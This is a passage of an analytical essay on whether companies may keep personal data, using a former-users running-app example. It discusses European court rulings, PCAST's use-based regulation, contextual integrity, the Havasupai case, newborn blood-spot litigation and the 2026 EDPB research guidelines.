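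These rulings support the consent view less than the quotations suggest, because an interference counts as a wrong only if the state cannot justify it. The state has to show that it acted under a proper law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. States have done this without the person's consent. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), a case included in the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Personal data protection* (2024), the police tracked a man by GPS for about three months because they suspected him of involvement in bomb attacks. The court agreed that they had interfered with his private life but found no violation, because less intrusive methods had not been enough and the crimes were very serious.

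The British government also offered a serious justification. It reported that by September 2005 its database held 181,000 profiles that people could have had destroyed before the law changed in 2001. Of these, 8,251 had matched traces from crime scenes, in cases involving 13,079 offences, including 109 murders. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the larger database had helped the police, though it noted that the figures did not show how many convictions had depended on keeping unconvicted people's samples. It condemned the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power, which let the police keep material from people of any age, after an arrest for even a minor offence, with no time limit and little chance of removal. The court contrasted this with Scotland, where the police could also keep unconvicted people's DNA without their consent, but only if they were adults charged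 with violent or sexual offences, and only for three years, with a possible extension of two more.

One detail of the case does favour the consent view. The same British law required the police to destroy volunteers' samples on request, although a volunteer's DNA was about as useful to the database as a suspect's. The government said it was keeping the samples of S. and Marper only to enlarge the database, and the court found this difficult to reconcile with the volunteers' right to have theirs destroyed.

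In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Data Retention Directive failed because its interference went beyond what was strictly necessary, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014). The lack of consent was not the deciding factor.

The legal version of the argument therefore establishes a wrong only where the justification for keeping the data fails, and it doesn't require proof of harm. Whether people should receive money for losing control of their data is a separate question. S. and Marper had each asked for £5,000 for distress and anxiety. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the United Kingdom had violated their rights, but it awarded them only legal costs and no damages because it considered the finding itself sufficient satisfaction.

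### From police files to a running app

Both judgments, like the German census decision, concern what states do. Private companies held the records in *Digital Rights Ireland*, but only because the law required them to. A police force can also arrest someone because of what it has on file, which a running company cannot do. Anyone who cites these cases against the company has to explain why they apply to it.

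A lawyer might begin with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to protect people's private lives from other private parties, including companies to some extent. In *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights heard a complaint from a medical representative whose employer had dismissed him on the basis of GPS data from his company car. The court decided that Portugal had protected him adequately, since he had known about the tracker and the Portuguese appeal court had taken into account only the distances he drove. But the Portuguese court had weighed the employer's interests against his, and the employer won because it wanted to monitor expenses, so the ruling falls some way short of a rule that companies always need consent.

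A more philosophical argument is that some companies have power over people comparable to a state's. Khawaja (2024), in *Push Back Harder*, points out that hardly anyone can avoid health care, education, employment, finance, housing and insurance. Providers typically demand personal data at first contact, and people have no say in what the providers later do with it. Khawaja taught philosophy for many years and now works for a company that manages hospitals' revenue, so he has direct experience of the system.

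His argument is convincing for a hospital but much less so for a running app, which people can easily do without. The former users fall somewhere in between, because they were free to join and leave but could not get their routes back by leaving. If the company ignores requests to delete the file and nobody makes it comply, they have little more choice about the file than S. and Marper had about theirs.

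### Diaries, archives and ordinary records

Taken literally, the first premise rules out many practices that almost nobody considers wrong. A woman who writes in her diary about a quarrel with her brother keeps information about him without his consent. A bank does the same when it keeps a record of an overdue loan, as does a hospital that keeps a file of complaints about a surgeon. The borrower and the surgeon would probably veto these records if they could.

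Supporters of the consent view could keep the premise and say that an important interest overrides the claim in these cases. That works for the loan and the complaints, because other people need those records. But it is odd to say this about the diary, because nobody should have to show that her diary serves an important interest before writing in it.

It seems better to restrict the premise, and existing law suggests ways to do so. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. In *S. and Marper*, the European Court of Human Rights recalled an older decision that keeping anonymous photographs of people at a public demonstration was not an interference, largely because the authorities had neither entered the photographs in a data-processing system nor tried to identify anyone. Perhaps, then, the claim holds only against organisations with searchable files.

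However, that restriction doesn't quite fit the cases. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Finnish rule that Jehovah's Witnesses preaching door to door must get people's consent before taking notes about them. A preacher's notes are arguably closer to a diary than to a police database, but the court considered consent necessary to prevent the disclosure of personal and sensitive data.

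The example of the overstaying guest suggests what is probably the most plausible restriction. A person would have a claim over information that she gave someone for a limited task, or was compelled to give, once the task is over. This permits the sister's diary and lets the bank keep its record at least until the borrower has repaid. The claim still covers the running routes. But the consent view now depends on what the task was, which brings it much closer to the strict view. The main remaining difference is that the holder can't set the limit on its own, so a company could not gain the right to keep more by announcing a broader purpose to people who never agreed to it.

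Supporters of the domination argument have less trouble with diaries, because most diarists have no real power over the people they write about. A diarist who has recorded her employer's affair does have such power, and he may have grounds for complaint. The harder problem for these supporters is what philosophers call "cheap domination": if the ability to interfere is enough, practically everyone dominates everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class of students, who could force their professor out of the room if they all decided to. Pettit's followers reply that each student has reason to think the others won't join in, so the professor needn't take the possibility seriously. A company with a searchable file doesn't need strangers to join in, and it could act against thousands of people at once.

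### Do good intentions help?

Many people will still feel that intention matters. A company that keeps old routes to blackmail its customers seems to be doing something much worse than one that forgot to delete them.

Supporters of the consent view can agree that intentions matter if they separate whether an act is permissible from how much blame someone deserves for it. A traveller who falls asleep in the wrong hotel room by mistake has no more right to the bed than one who picked the lock, though we would blame him much less. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it treated Digi's oversight as irrelevant. A malicious plan may be a second wrong, in addition to keeping the data, but supporters deny that a benevolent plan makes it permissible to keep the data without consent.

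The French blood donation service meant well when it recorded a would-be donor as a man who has sex with men, a group it excluded from donating. He had refused to answer questions about his sex life, so the entry was speculation, and the service planned to keep it until 2278. In *Drelon v. France* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that such records help to keep blood safe but still found a violation.

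If the objection to stockpiling is domination, another reason to discount good intentions is that the people who have them may not stay in charge. The founders of the running company may sincerely intend to use the routes only for medical research, but if they sell the company, the buyer gets the routes and may not have the same scruples.

Supporters have to concede that a sufficiently important need might justify keeping data without consent, even though good intentions are not enough. Uzun lost his case because the police were investigating bombings, and he would presumably have won if they had tracked him out of curiosity. Supporters can reply that the need for the tracking made the difference, not the officers' state of mind. That is probably right, but it makes "wrong whatever the holder intends" a more modest claim than it sounds.

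### Consent without limits, and limits without consent

The domination argument faces a more serious problem, because it doesn't really support a requirement of consent. If a runner ticks a box letting the company keep her routes for ever, the company has the same power over her as if it had kept them without her consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar complaint about work in the labour republican tradition. A worker may be free to choose his employer, but if he can't earn a living without one, he still has to accept a master.

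The natural reply is that consent must be ongoing. If the runner can withdraw it at any time, and the company must then delete her routes, she controls its power. The GDPR gives people a right to withdraw consent. But that right protects her only if the company deletes the routes or somebody can force it to, and then the enforceable rule seems to matter more than her original agreement.

Stahl (2016), in *Indiscriminate mass surveillance and the public sphere*, argues that even an agent with all the information it needs to interfere with someone can almost always be stopped by other means, such as strong constitutional rights. If those protections are missing, he argues, their absence leads to domination, not the surveillance alone. The domination argument therefore cannot show that even mass surveillance is intrinsically wrong. Stahl does object to mass surveillance, but because it takes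 away groups' collective control over who is present in their discussions. He was writing about governments, and his point may be stronger for companies, since an operating company, unlike a government, cannot try to repeal the laws that restrain it.

Defenders of the domination argument can answer that a rule protects people only if it is enforced. The file still exists, and a thief, a careless employee or a later parliament could undo the protection, though how likely that is depends on the facts. This is a good reason to delete the data or tighten the limits, but not to ask permission. Roberts thinks citizens escape domination by taking part, as equals, in making the rules about privacy, and he does not propose individual consent as the remedy. On his view, anyone who follows those rules is carrying out the citizens' collective will, so a runner who had a real say in the rules and was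 outvoted would apparently have no complaint of domination, even if nobody ever asked her about her own routes.

Suppose one company gets permission from all its users to keep their routes, and may then do whatever it likes with them. Another never asks, but an independent body holds the only key to the data and can release it only under rules the company cannot change. If the trespass argument is right, the first company has done nothing wrong and the second has wronged everyone in its files. The domination argument implies nearly the reverse. Someone who wants to make consent essential therefore has to rely mainly on the trespass argument, and needs a convincing account of which information people have authority over. The domination argument instead implies that nobody should have a stockpile of data without enforceable limits on what they can do with it.

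## The view that rules should govern uses, not collection

If the main goal is to have enforceable limits on what a company can do with the data it holds, the law could perhaps focus on those limits and much less on what the company collects or how long it keeps it. Supporters of this use-based view would let data holders collect and store data fairly freely but punish them for harmful uses, such as raising a runner's insurance premium because of her old routes.

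The main text for this view is *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading American scientists and engineers. In January 2014 President Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to review "big data" and privacy, and PCAST studied the technical side. Its members included Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, and Mundie sat on the report's working group. PCAST's job was to say which kinds of policy were technically feasible, not to recommend privacy policies. Most of its case against limits on collection is therefore that they won't work, rather than that nobody is entitled to them.

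### What PCAST meant by a use

PCAST's first recommendation was that policymakers should pay more attention to "actual uses" of data and less to how organisations collect and analyse it. It defined an actual use as a specific event that can harm a person or a class of people, or have some other bad consequence for them. These events nearly always involve a program acting on the raw data or on the results of analysing it. According to PCAST, neither the data nor the program does harm alone, and harm comes from "the confluence of the two". A runner's old routes don't harm her while they are only stored, and a program that sets insurance premiums can't raise hers because of her running if it has no information about her. She is harmed when the program uses a score based on her routes to raise her premium.

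PCAST separated the organisations that collect data from those that analyse it and those that use the results. In the running example, the app company collects the routes, a data firm might train the health model, and an insurer might buy the scores. PCAST would attribute the harm to the insurer. It did not count analysis as a use, because analysis doesn't directly affect the person and outsiders may never see it. By this definition, the data firm could infer that a particular runner probably has a weak heart without "using" her data, as long as nobody published or acted on the inference. European law, by contrast, treats even storage as processing that needs a justification.

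PCAST defined harm more broadly than use. Its examples of harm include publishing private facts inferred from harmless-looking data, tracking a person's movements, drawing false conclusions from a statistical profile, and identifying someone who wishes to stay anonymous. It deliberately left out a general right to fair treatment, which it thought impossible to make specific enough, and a right to know what others know about oneself.

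The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, writing about the US Constitution's limits on government searches, also held that the greatest threats to privacy now come from secondary uses of information, not from its collection. But in *A Cyber Age Privacy Doctrine*, he counted how a holder stores, combines and analyses information among the things that can violate privacy. A regulator who followed him could step in when the data firm built a profile of the runner, before any insurer saw it.

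### Why limits on collection and retention might fail

Supporters of the use-based view usually begin by arguing that consent fails. PCAST wrote that people read and understand privacy notices before clicking only in "some fantasy world." It described a kind of market failure in which companies offer complex terms backed by lawyers and users give them a few seconds. Landau (2015), writing in *Science*, adds that notice makes little sense when information is collected in a great many small amounts.

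The legal scholars Fred Cate and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger developed this criticism in *Notice and Consent in a World of Big Data* (2013), after Microsoft sponsored a series of discussions among regulators, executives, advocates and academics. Mayer-Schönberger was blunter in a speech to privacy professionals in Brussels. According to Pfeifle, in *Keynote*, he said that informational self-determination, the right that the German constitutional court had recognised in the census case, had become "a formality devoid of meaning and import", and that people could click to accept or "remain outside modern society".

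A defender of purpose limitation can agree with nearly all of this. Data minimisation and storage limitation apply whether or not the user clicked "agree", so PCAST needed reasons other than the failure of consent to doubt those rules.

PCAST doubted limits on collection because, it argued, nobody can tell when collecting data how revealing the data will turn out to be. Somebody may later combine it with another source, or invent an algorithm that extracts facts no one knew it contained. Sensors also collect more than their purpose requires. A burglar alarm that responds to gestures may contain an ordinary phone camera, because standard parts are cheap, and that camera records much besides gestures. PCAST did accept that people can in principle recognise "over-collection", in which a program gathers information unrelated to its stated purpose. An example would be the list of wireless networks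 that the running app didn't need.

On retention, PCAST argued that a holder often can't find all the data it has about someone, since some of it is latent, like a face in the background of a video. Copies sit in many places, and anyone who can see data can copy it. PCAST concluded that the only safe assumption is that data, once created, is permanent. It also didn't trust anonymisation, citing researchers who put names to profiles from a public genome project by matching them with voter rolls and other sources. Between 84 and 97 per cent of the names they assigned were correct.

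These arguments are much stronger for video than for the old running routes. The company presumably stores the routes by user account, so it can find a former user's routes as easily as it once displayed them to her. PCAST itself distinguished latent information from data that a company knows it holds about known people, and said that government could set retention rules for the latter in the sectors it regulates. It also suggested stricter liability for harm from archived data, expecting companies to respond by holding less data or protecting it better.

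If a company can't find all its data on a runner, it also seems odd to say that it can control everything anyone does with that data. PCAST hoped that software would attach rules to data and keep them attached when someone copied it, but whether software can do this is an engineering question. PCAST had a better answer for some uses. For example, a law that forbids insurers to set premiums by heart risk applies wherever the insurer got the information, even if no rule on collection would have covered the source.

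### The value of uses nobody has thought of

The positive case for keeping data is that people often discover its best uses late. Mundie argued for this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2014, under the heading "privacy pragmatism". O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices, will our privacy regulations be good enough?* quotes his warning that tight limits on collection and retention could deprive individuals and society of "a hugely valuable resource". Mayer-Schönberger compared discarding data to throwing away materials that could be recycled. He said data always had value beyond its first use, but storing and reusing it used to cost too much.

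Old data resembles a financial option, which is a right to buy or sell something later without any obligation to do so. Suppose nobody knows today what the routes could be used for. If the company deletes them and a doctor discovers in five years that changes in running pace predict heart failure, the company can't get them back. If it keeps them and no use appears, it can delete them then, having paid only for storage. So keeping them looks sensible even if a discovery is unlikely. A regulator also can't show that the routes aren't worth keeping, because their value depends on a discovery that hasn't happened.

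That is a decent argument for the company, which owns the option, but it's less clear that it should persuade the runner. Someone who sells a financial option charges for it because she may lose money if the buyer exercises it. The runner bears the risk that her routes leak or reach her insurer, and she gets nothing in return once she has closed her account.

Not knowing what someone might learn from the routes also means not knowing how much harm that could do. Keeping them isn't always reversible either, since the company can delete its own copy but not a thief's. A supporter would answer that the law can forbid harmful uses as they appear and allow good ones, so the public keeps most of the benefit. But then the option-value argument depends on rules about use working, so it can't be a reason to rely on them.

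Another difficulty is that Mundie's main example involves data that already had a purpose. In 2011, researchers at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente used old medical records to study whether mothers' use of antidepressants was linked to autism in their children. They could do so only because the company had collected the records for other reasons and kept them, but a health-care company needs medical records to treat its patients. The example is good evidence for allowing secondary use in research, which European law already favours, but much weaker evidence for keeping files that have no purpose.

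Scholars disagree about how far European law obstructs such discoveries. In *Incompatible*, Zarsky (2017) argues that the GDPR's treatment of purpose specification, data minimisation, automated decisions and special categories such as health is incompatible with the prospects of big data analysis. The first two conflict with big data analysis, as they do with machine learning, because it looks for patterns nobody can name beforehand. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016) were more hopeful in *Regime Change?*, finding that the GDPR tightened the rules on collection but had a mixed effect on purpose and retention, and that it left one surprising route by which member states could permit big data on a much larger scale. If they are right, someone could accept the option-value argument without wanting to abandon purpose limitation altogether.

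### What regulating uses would take

Serious supporters of this view still want companies to be regulated. Mayer-Schönberger proposed letting companies reuse data for new purposes without asking people again, provided they assess the risks, put safeguards in place, and accept legal liability if they do either badly. Regulators would get larger budgets and more power, since individuals rarely enforce their own rights.

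PCAST wanted records of where data came from and who had used it, so that auditors could detect violations. It also suggested standards of accuracy, a way for people to correct mistakes, and financial compensation when the consequences were bad enough. Organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union or *Consumer Reports* could publish privacy standards and check apps against them, so that users could choose a set of standards instead of reading notices. PCAST thought technical controls would work only if the law backed them with civil or criminal penalties. Mundie wanted violations treated as serious crimes, like fraud, because a company might regard even a large fine as a cost of doing business.

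The United States already has laws of this general kind. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers and health insurers from using genetic data in certain decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers credit bureaus, whose business is much closer to stockpiling. They compile files on the debts and payments of most American adults and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers.

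The Act lists the purposes for which a bureau may supply a report, but it doesn't require the bureau to get someone's permission before opening a file on her. A lender that turns her down because of a report must tell her so, and she can then see her file and dispute errors in it. Bureaus must leave most negative information out of their reports after seven years, with exceptions for things like large loans. This limit applies only to reports, so an old debt can stay in the bureau's file. A strict storage rule would require the bureau to justify keeping it.

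A similar law for running data might allow medical research, forbid sales to insurers, and require anyone who bases a decision about a runner on her routes to tell her. Much of the law's protection would come from this duty to tell her. Unlike someone refused a loan, a runner who sees fewer advertisements for good jobs doesn't know that a decision has gone against her, so she has no reason to check the file.

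The Act's record is mixed. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on Big Data, Privacy, and the FCRA* contains the abstract of a 2013 essay on the Act by Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley privacy scholar and lead author of the GDPR account used earlier. He argues that big data is not new, because consumer reporting had already reached that scale in the 1960s. He credits the Act with giving people more transparency and fairer procedures, but thinks it failed to make the bureaus accountable. That is fairly discouraging for a law with a public list of permitted uses and half a century of enforcement, though it doesn't show that limits on collection would have done better.

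### Who decides what counts as harm

Hoofnagle's broader objection is that companies would decide which uses are harmful. In a 2014 article for *Slate*, which O'Reilly quotes, he wrote that supporters of use regulation "are actually arguing for broad deregulation of information privacy". With no limits on collection, companies would gather everything they could and then approve their own plans for it. He added that outsiders could not detect violations, and that larger stores of data would attract the police and other government agencies.

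The answer depends on who decides which uses are acceptable. O'Reilly points out that in the older American laws the government specifies what companies may do, whereas recent proposals tend to let industry judge. Cate and Mayer-Schönberger wanted data users to weigh the likely benefits and harms of each proposed use. They admitted that this is hard because of the "intangible and subjective nature" of many perceived harms. The result is even harder to trust if the company doing the weighing makes money from a favourable answer. IAPP's *So glad you didn't say that*, a reply to Mayer-Schönberger's speech, made much the same complaint, that the company would determine which secondary uses were acceptable.

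Some American supporters want regulators to wait for evidence of harm. The Technology Policy Institute (2014), a think tank, called such evidence the threshold question for any privacy regulation. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *When Considering Federal Privacy Legislation* favors judging companies' practices case by case, by their outcomes for consumers, so that the law doesn't block innovations that would help people. That worry is reasonable, but this approach gives the runner little protection against an irreversible mistake, such as the disclosure of her illness to her employer.

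Defenders of PCAST can better reply that a legislature can write the list of forbidden uses, since PCAST left policymakers to choose which harms deserved regulation. Defenders can also point out that self-assessment is not peculiar to the use-based view, because European companies make the first judgement too when they apply the compatibility test or weigh their own legitimate interests. But a European company must also justify storing the data, so a regulator can object before the company does anything else with it.

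The complaint about detection is harder to answer. Unlawful storage can go unnoticed too, as Digi's test database did until a hacker found it. But an inspector who finds a file that the company had no reason to keep has found the violation. Under a rule about use, she would still have to work out what people did with the file, from logs that the company itself keeps.

Schneier (2014), in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, suspects that companies worry less about limits on use because they expect to loosen them gradually through politics once they have the data. He offers no evidence of such a plan, but the incentive is real, since a company with twenty years of routes has much more to gain from a weaker rule than a company with none.

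### Nissenbaum's reply

In *Deregulating Collection*, Nissenbaum (2017) calls the position "big data exceptionalism" because it treats the benefits of data science as a reason to exempt collection from ordinary privacy requirements. She argues that it relies on ambiguous key terms, flawed arguments and exaggerated claims about what the public stands to lose. In her view, it guarantees none of the promised benefits and undermines individual freedom. She also finds it suspicious that the position suits the dominant companies' business model so well.

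Mundie's job and Microsoft's sponsorship of the discussions with Cate and Mayer-Schönberger give that suspicion some basis. It is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them. The truth of PCAST's claim that video contains more than anyone can catalogue, for example, doesn't depend on who made it.

A more serious problem is that the word "use" is ambiguous. PCAST's sense excludes analysis, but most people would probably say that a company had used a customer's routes if it had searched them to find out where she spends her nights. If "use" covers that search, regulating uses becomes a much more demanding policy, because companies would have to justify much of what PCAST wanted to leave alone. If it doesn't, the claim that harm comes only from use looks more like a consequence of the definition than a discovery.

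In her lecture at Brown University, Nissenbaum gave the example of Google's Street View cars, which had picked up unencrypted Wi-Fi signals while photographing streets. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection* (2016), she said that this collection would not be an issue for anyone who accepted big data exceptionalism. She is right about anyone who thinks that only uses matter. PCAST could reply that the signals were over-collection, because they had nothing to do with photographing streets. But PCAST would then be conceding that regulators can sometimes identify unnecessary data at the start, as data minimisation requires.

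*Data Minding*, a critical reply to Mundie in *Foreign Affairs*, notes that organisations can't abuse or lose data they were never able to collect or keep. *Why Collection Matters* (Brookman and Hans, 2013) likewise argues that consumers have an interest in whether their data is collected at all, partly because of what may go wrong later. A regulator who governs only uses has to anticipate each kind of misuse, whereas deleting data protects people even against misuses nobody has thought of. But as Mundie argued, deletion also prevents good uses that nobody has thought of yet.

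### How much depends on the facts

Much of this dispute is about whether regulators can control uses. If they could stop every insurer, thief and curious employee from doing harm with the old routes, most of the practical reasons for deleting them would disappear, and it would seem wasteful to destroy data that might help prevent heart disease. But if regulators missed almost all misuse, even someone who cares only about harmful uses should want strict limits on collection and storage, since those limits would be the best available way to prevent such uses.

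The real world is somewhere in between, and the answer probably varies with the use. A regulator can check fairly easily whether insurers use a heart score in their pricing formulas, but not whether an employee has looked up his former wife. Nissenbaum said that regulators had yet to succeed in controlling how companies use data. PCAST was optimistic about auditing, but it described the technology as "still somewhat ad hoc" and was forecasting what large cloud providers could build within five years. How often valuable discoveries need data that had no other reason to exist is also an empirical question, which the option-value argument alone can't settle.

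Even with better evidence, a supporter of the consent view would still object to the perfectly controlled file, because the runner never agreed to let the company keep it. Evidence also would not settle whether a company may impose even a small risk on former users for a discovery that would mostly benefit other people. PCAST said that the benefits of big data are, or can be, greater than any new harms. Even if the total benefits are greater, the runner whose premium goes up may not share in them.

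## Middle views based on social setting and on broad consent

The middle views based on social setting and on broad consent would both let the running company use its old routes for some unforeseen purposes, but neither would let the company alone decide which ones.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity" defines privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", rather than as secrecy or control over information. Bit by Bit, a textbook on social research, quotes this phrase in *Privacy* and gives the example of medical records. Many patients wouldn't mind if their doctor sent their records to another doctor, but they would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

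To compare such cases, Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes an information flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (her "transmission principle"). The table applies these parameters to the running app.

| Parameter | Drawing her map | Heart study at a hospital | Score sold to an insurer |
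|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The runner | The runner | The runner |
| Sender | The runner, through her phone | The company | The company |
| Recipient | The company | Medical researchers | The insurer |
| Type of information | Where and how fast she ran | Her routes, linked to her medical record | A forecast of her health |
| Terms | The company draws maps while she has an account | Confidentiality, with outside review | Sale without her knowledge |

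Both new uses change everything except the subject, yet most people would probably object much more to the insurer. The theory can explain this, because medical research has well-known norms of confidentiality and review, whereas no norm of running for pleasure entitles an insurer to buy a forecast of a runner's health. Consent is one of many possible terms. Slides for a talk by Nissenbaum (2013) also list buying, selling, stewardship, and disclosure with a warrant. The theory has an advantage over a rule that depends on the holder's stated purpose, because a holder can't change the norms of a setting by rewriting its privacy notice.

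The theory is harder to apply to stockpiling, because it judges flows of data and stored data isn't moving. A supporter can treat the time limit as one of the terms on which data is shared. If runners share their routes on the understanding that the company needs them only while the account is open, keeping them longer breaks those terms even if nobody else receives them. That seems a fair reading of what the runners expected, but it depends mostly on an understanding that nobody wrote down.

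GPS data raises another difficulty, which Nissenbaum recognises. Her norms apply to meaningful types of information, such as a diagnosis or a home address, but bare coordinates seem to have no meaning until somebody interprets them. If no norm covers the coordinates, the company can collect them freely, and whether it may infer a heart condition becomes a question only later.

A more general objection is that the norms may be unsettled. The first step in PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a guide to applying the theory, is to identify the relevant institution, relationship or activity. A running app is a little like a coach, a map shop and a clinic. A coach might reasonably mention an alarming change of pace to a runner's doctor, but it would be inappropriate for a map shop even to notice the change. Whoever chooses the comparison largely settles the answer, much as the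 choice between "drawing maps" and "helping people exercise" did in the compatibility test.

Norms may also follow what companies do. If every fitness app sold its users' routes for ten years, people would come to expect it, and the sales would be acceptable under a theory based only on expectations. Nissenbaum answers that established norms are only a starting point, and that good norms promote the values and aims of the setting. Patients tell doctors embarrassing things because doctors keep them confidential. If doctors sold their records, patients would start to hide symptoms, and medicine would work less well however normal the sales became. This answer is convincing for medicine, where people broadly agree about what the institution is for. It is less useful for a running app, because the runner wants maps, the company wants revenue, and they have no shared aim by which to settle the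 conflict. The theory is therefore better for showing that a reuse has departed from the original arrangement than for judging whether a commercial departure is acceptable.

### Consent to research that nobody has designed yet

Medical researchers faced the problem of unforeseen uses long before app companies did. A blood sample can last for decades in a freezer, and someone may invent a valuable test for it long after the original study has ended.

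With specific consent, a donor agrees to one described study, and anyone who wants the sample for another must ask again. By then some donors will have moved or died. With broad consent, the donor agrees once to future studies within a stated area, such as cancer research, whereas blanket consent sets no limits. With dynamic consent, researchers stay in contact with the donor, usually online, so that they can ask about each new project when they know what it is.

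A broad consent form can't describe future studies in detail, so other protections have to make up for what is missing. Researchers may only do studies within the area stated on the form. An ethics committee reviews each project once it is proposed. Donors can withdraw, and public reporting tells them what researchers are doing. Without that information, they would have little reason to withdraw. The protections depend on each other, and a dispute in Arizona shows what can happen when a form is broad but the protections are weak.

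### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have a high rate of diabetes. In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from tribe members, and more than 200 eventually gave samples. Members said they had agreed to research on diabetes. The consent form they signed was much broader and referred to "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

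The researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research especially upset the tribe because it implied that their ancestors came from Asia, whereas the Havasupai believe their people originated in the canyon. A member of the tribe found out in 2003, when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university.

The tribe and some of its members sued. The university's governing board settled in April 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the samples (Harmon, 2010, *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA*, *The New York Times*). The geneticist who led the work maintained that she had permission for wider genetic studies, but because of the settlement, no court decided whether she was right.

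She could argue that the form's wording covered the schizophrenia research, but hardly that it covered the study of migration. But people who gave blood after conversations about diabetes could reasonably think that those conversations limited how it would be used. Removing their names wouldn't have solved the problem, since the findings about inbreeding and origins concerned the whole tribe. A member who withdrew their own sample would still have been affected by the results from everyone else's. Any scheme based only on individual consent has this weakness, which is a reason for researchers to consult the group as well.

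### Newborn blood spots in the United States

Hospitals in the United States prick newborns' heels to test for rare diseases, and some states keep the leftover dried blood for research. Parents have challenged this in several states. Texas settled a lawsuit in 2009 by agreeing to destroy more than five million samples kept without consent. In 2011 Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled that the state's genetic privacy law required written consent for uses beyond screening, and the state later destroyed about 1.1 million samples.

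The longest dispute was in Michigan. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Challenges to Dried Blood Spot Use in Michigan*, nine children and their parents sued the state health department in 2018. They argued that keeping and using the spots was an unreasonable search and seizure and violated the parents' right to direct their children's medical care. The trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived part of it in 2019. In a partial settlement in 2022, the state agreed to destroy more than three million spots.

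Michigan asked parents to tick a box allowing research on their newborns' blood spots. In 2023 the trial judge, Thomas Ludington, ruled largely for the parents. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the form didn't mention that researchers pay to use the spots or that the police can sometimes obtain them. A broad consent form can't describe studies that don't exist yet, but the state already knew about the payments and police access, so uncertainty about future research didn't justify omitting them.

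On 25 June 2025, three appeal judges unanimously reversed the ruling for the parents. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan's Baby Blood Testing System Legal, Sixth Circuit Says* (2025) quotes their view that "the literal act of storing" involves no medical treatment and doesn't intrude on bodily integrity. On 23 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the parents' petition, according to Law360's *Adam Kanuszewski, et al v. MI Dept of Health & Human Svcs*, so the judgment for the state stands.

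In *S. and Marper*, by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights treated the mere storing of DNA as an interference. But the American judges were deciding whether Michigan had violated particular constitutional rights, including a right about medical care. They could answer no without endorsing the form as a good way to get consent.

### What people accept when asked

*Public Opinion about the Importance of Privacy in Biobank Research* (Kaufman et al., 2009) reports a survey of 4,659 American adults about a proposed biobank, a store of samples and health data for research. Sixty per cent said they would take part, although 90 per cent would be concerned about privacy. Forty-eight per cent preferred to give broad consent, agreeing once to all research that an oversight panel approved, while 42 per cent preferred to decide on each project. Ninety-two per cent would allow academic researchers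 to use the data, but only 75 per cent would allow industry researchers to do so.

People may prefer to have a choice and still take part without one. *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 13,000 patients of 11 American health systems each read about one of three imaginary biobanks. One let donors choose among types of research, and the other two asked for broad consent, one with controlled data sharing and the other with open sharing. About 66 per cent of respondents were willing to join, and willingness didn't differ between the three versions. White and better-educated respondents were more willing than others. However, fewer than 16 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, and people who distrust researchers may well have ignored it.

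Tomlinson and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Concerns and the Willingness to Donate to a Research Biobank*, found that 68 per cent of their 1,599 respondents would give blanket consent, but support fell when the researchers described uses that some people find morally objectionable. This complicates the case for broad consent, because donors agree before anyone can describe the uses that might change their minds.

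All three surveys were about hypothetical medical biobanks, so they are weak evidence of what runners would accept from a company. Even if two-thirds of the former users would have agreed, the company has no permission from the rest.

### The European guidelines of 2026

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) explain how European regulators think the GDPR's research exceptions should work. They open with the question of what research is, since otherwise any company could claim the exceptions by calling its analysts scientists. The board lists six factors:

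- a methodical approach, with a hypothesis or at least a stated objective
- compliance with the ethical standards of the field
- verifiable results, open to criticism and shared with others
- qualified researchers who are free to choose their questions and methods and to publish
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, though the researchers may want to make money too
- the potential to contribute new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way

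A project that meets all six criteria qualifies as scientific research unless there is reason to think otherwise. If it misses some, the holder has to show why it should still qualify.

The GDPR's presumption that genuine research is compatible with the original purpose is a big concession, because it lets the data holder skip the compatibility test. The running company could study how its users' routes relate to heart disease without having to explain the connection between that research and its maps.

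The concession covers only compatibility, and the board also requires a holder to check that its original legal basis suits the new research. The running company presumably collected the routes under its contract with each runner, which doesn't cover a heart study, so it would need another basis. Legitimate interest is the obvious candidate, and the board gives research "significant weight" when balancing it against people's rights. But the board also treats sensitive facts inferred from ordinary data as specially protected, so a model that infers heart conditions would need explicit consent or another of the GDPR's exceptions for health data.

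The company would also have to tell the former users about the study early enough for them to object before it began. To make this possible, the board says that holders who expect to do research later should not knowingly delete people's contact details. That is sensible for a hospital that follows patients for decades, but it means the notice requirement, which is meant to protect people, gives holders a reason to keep more information about them.

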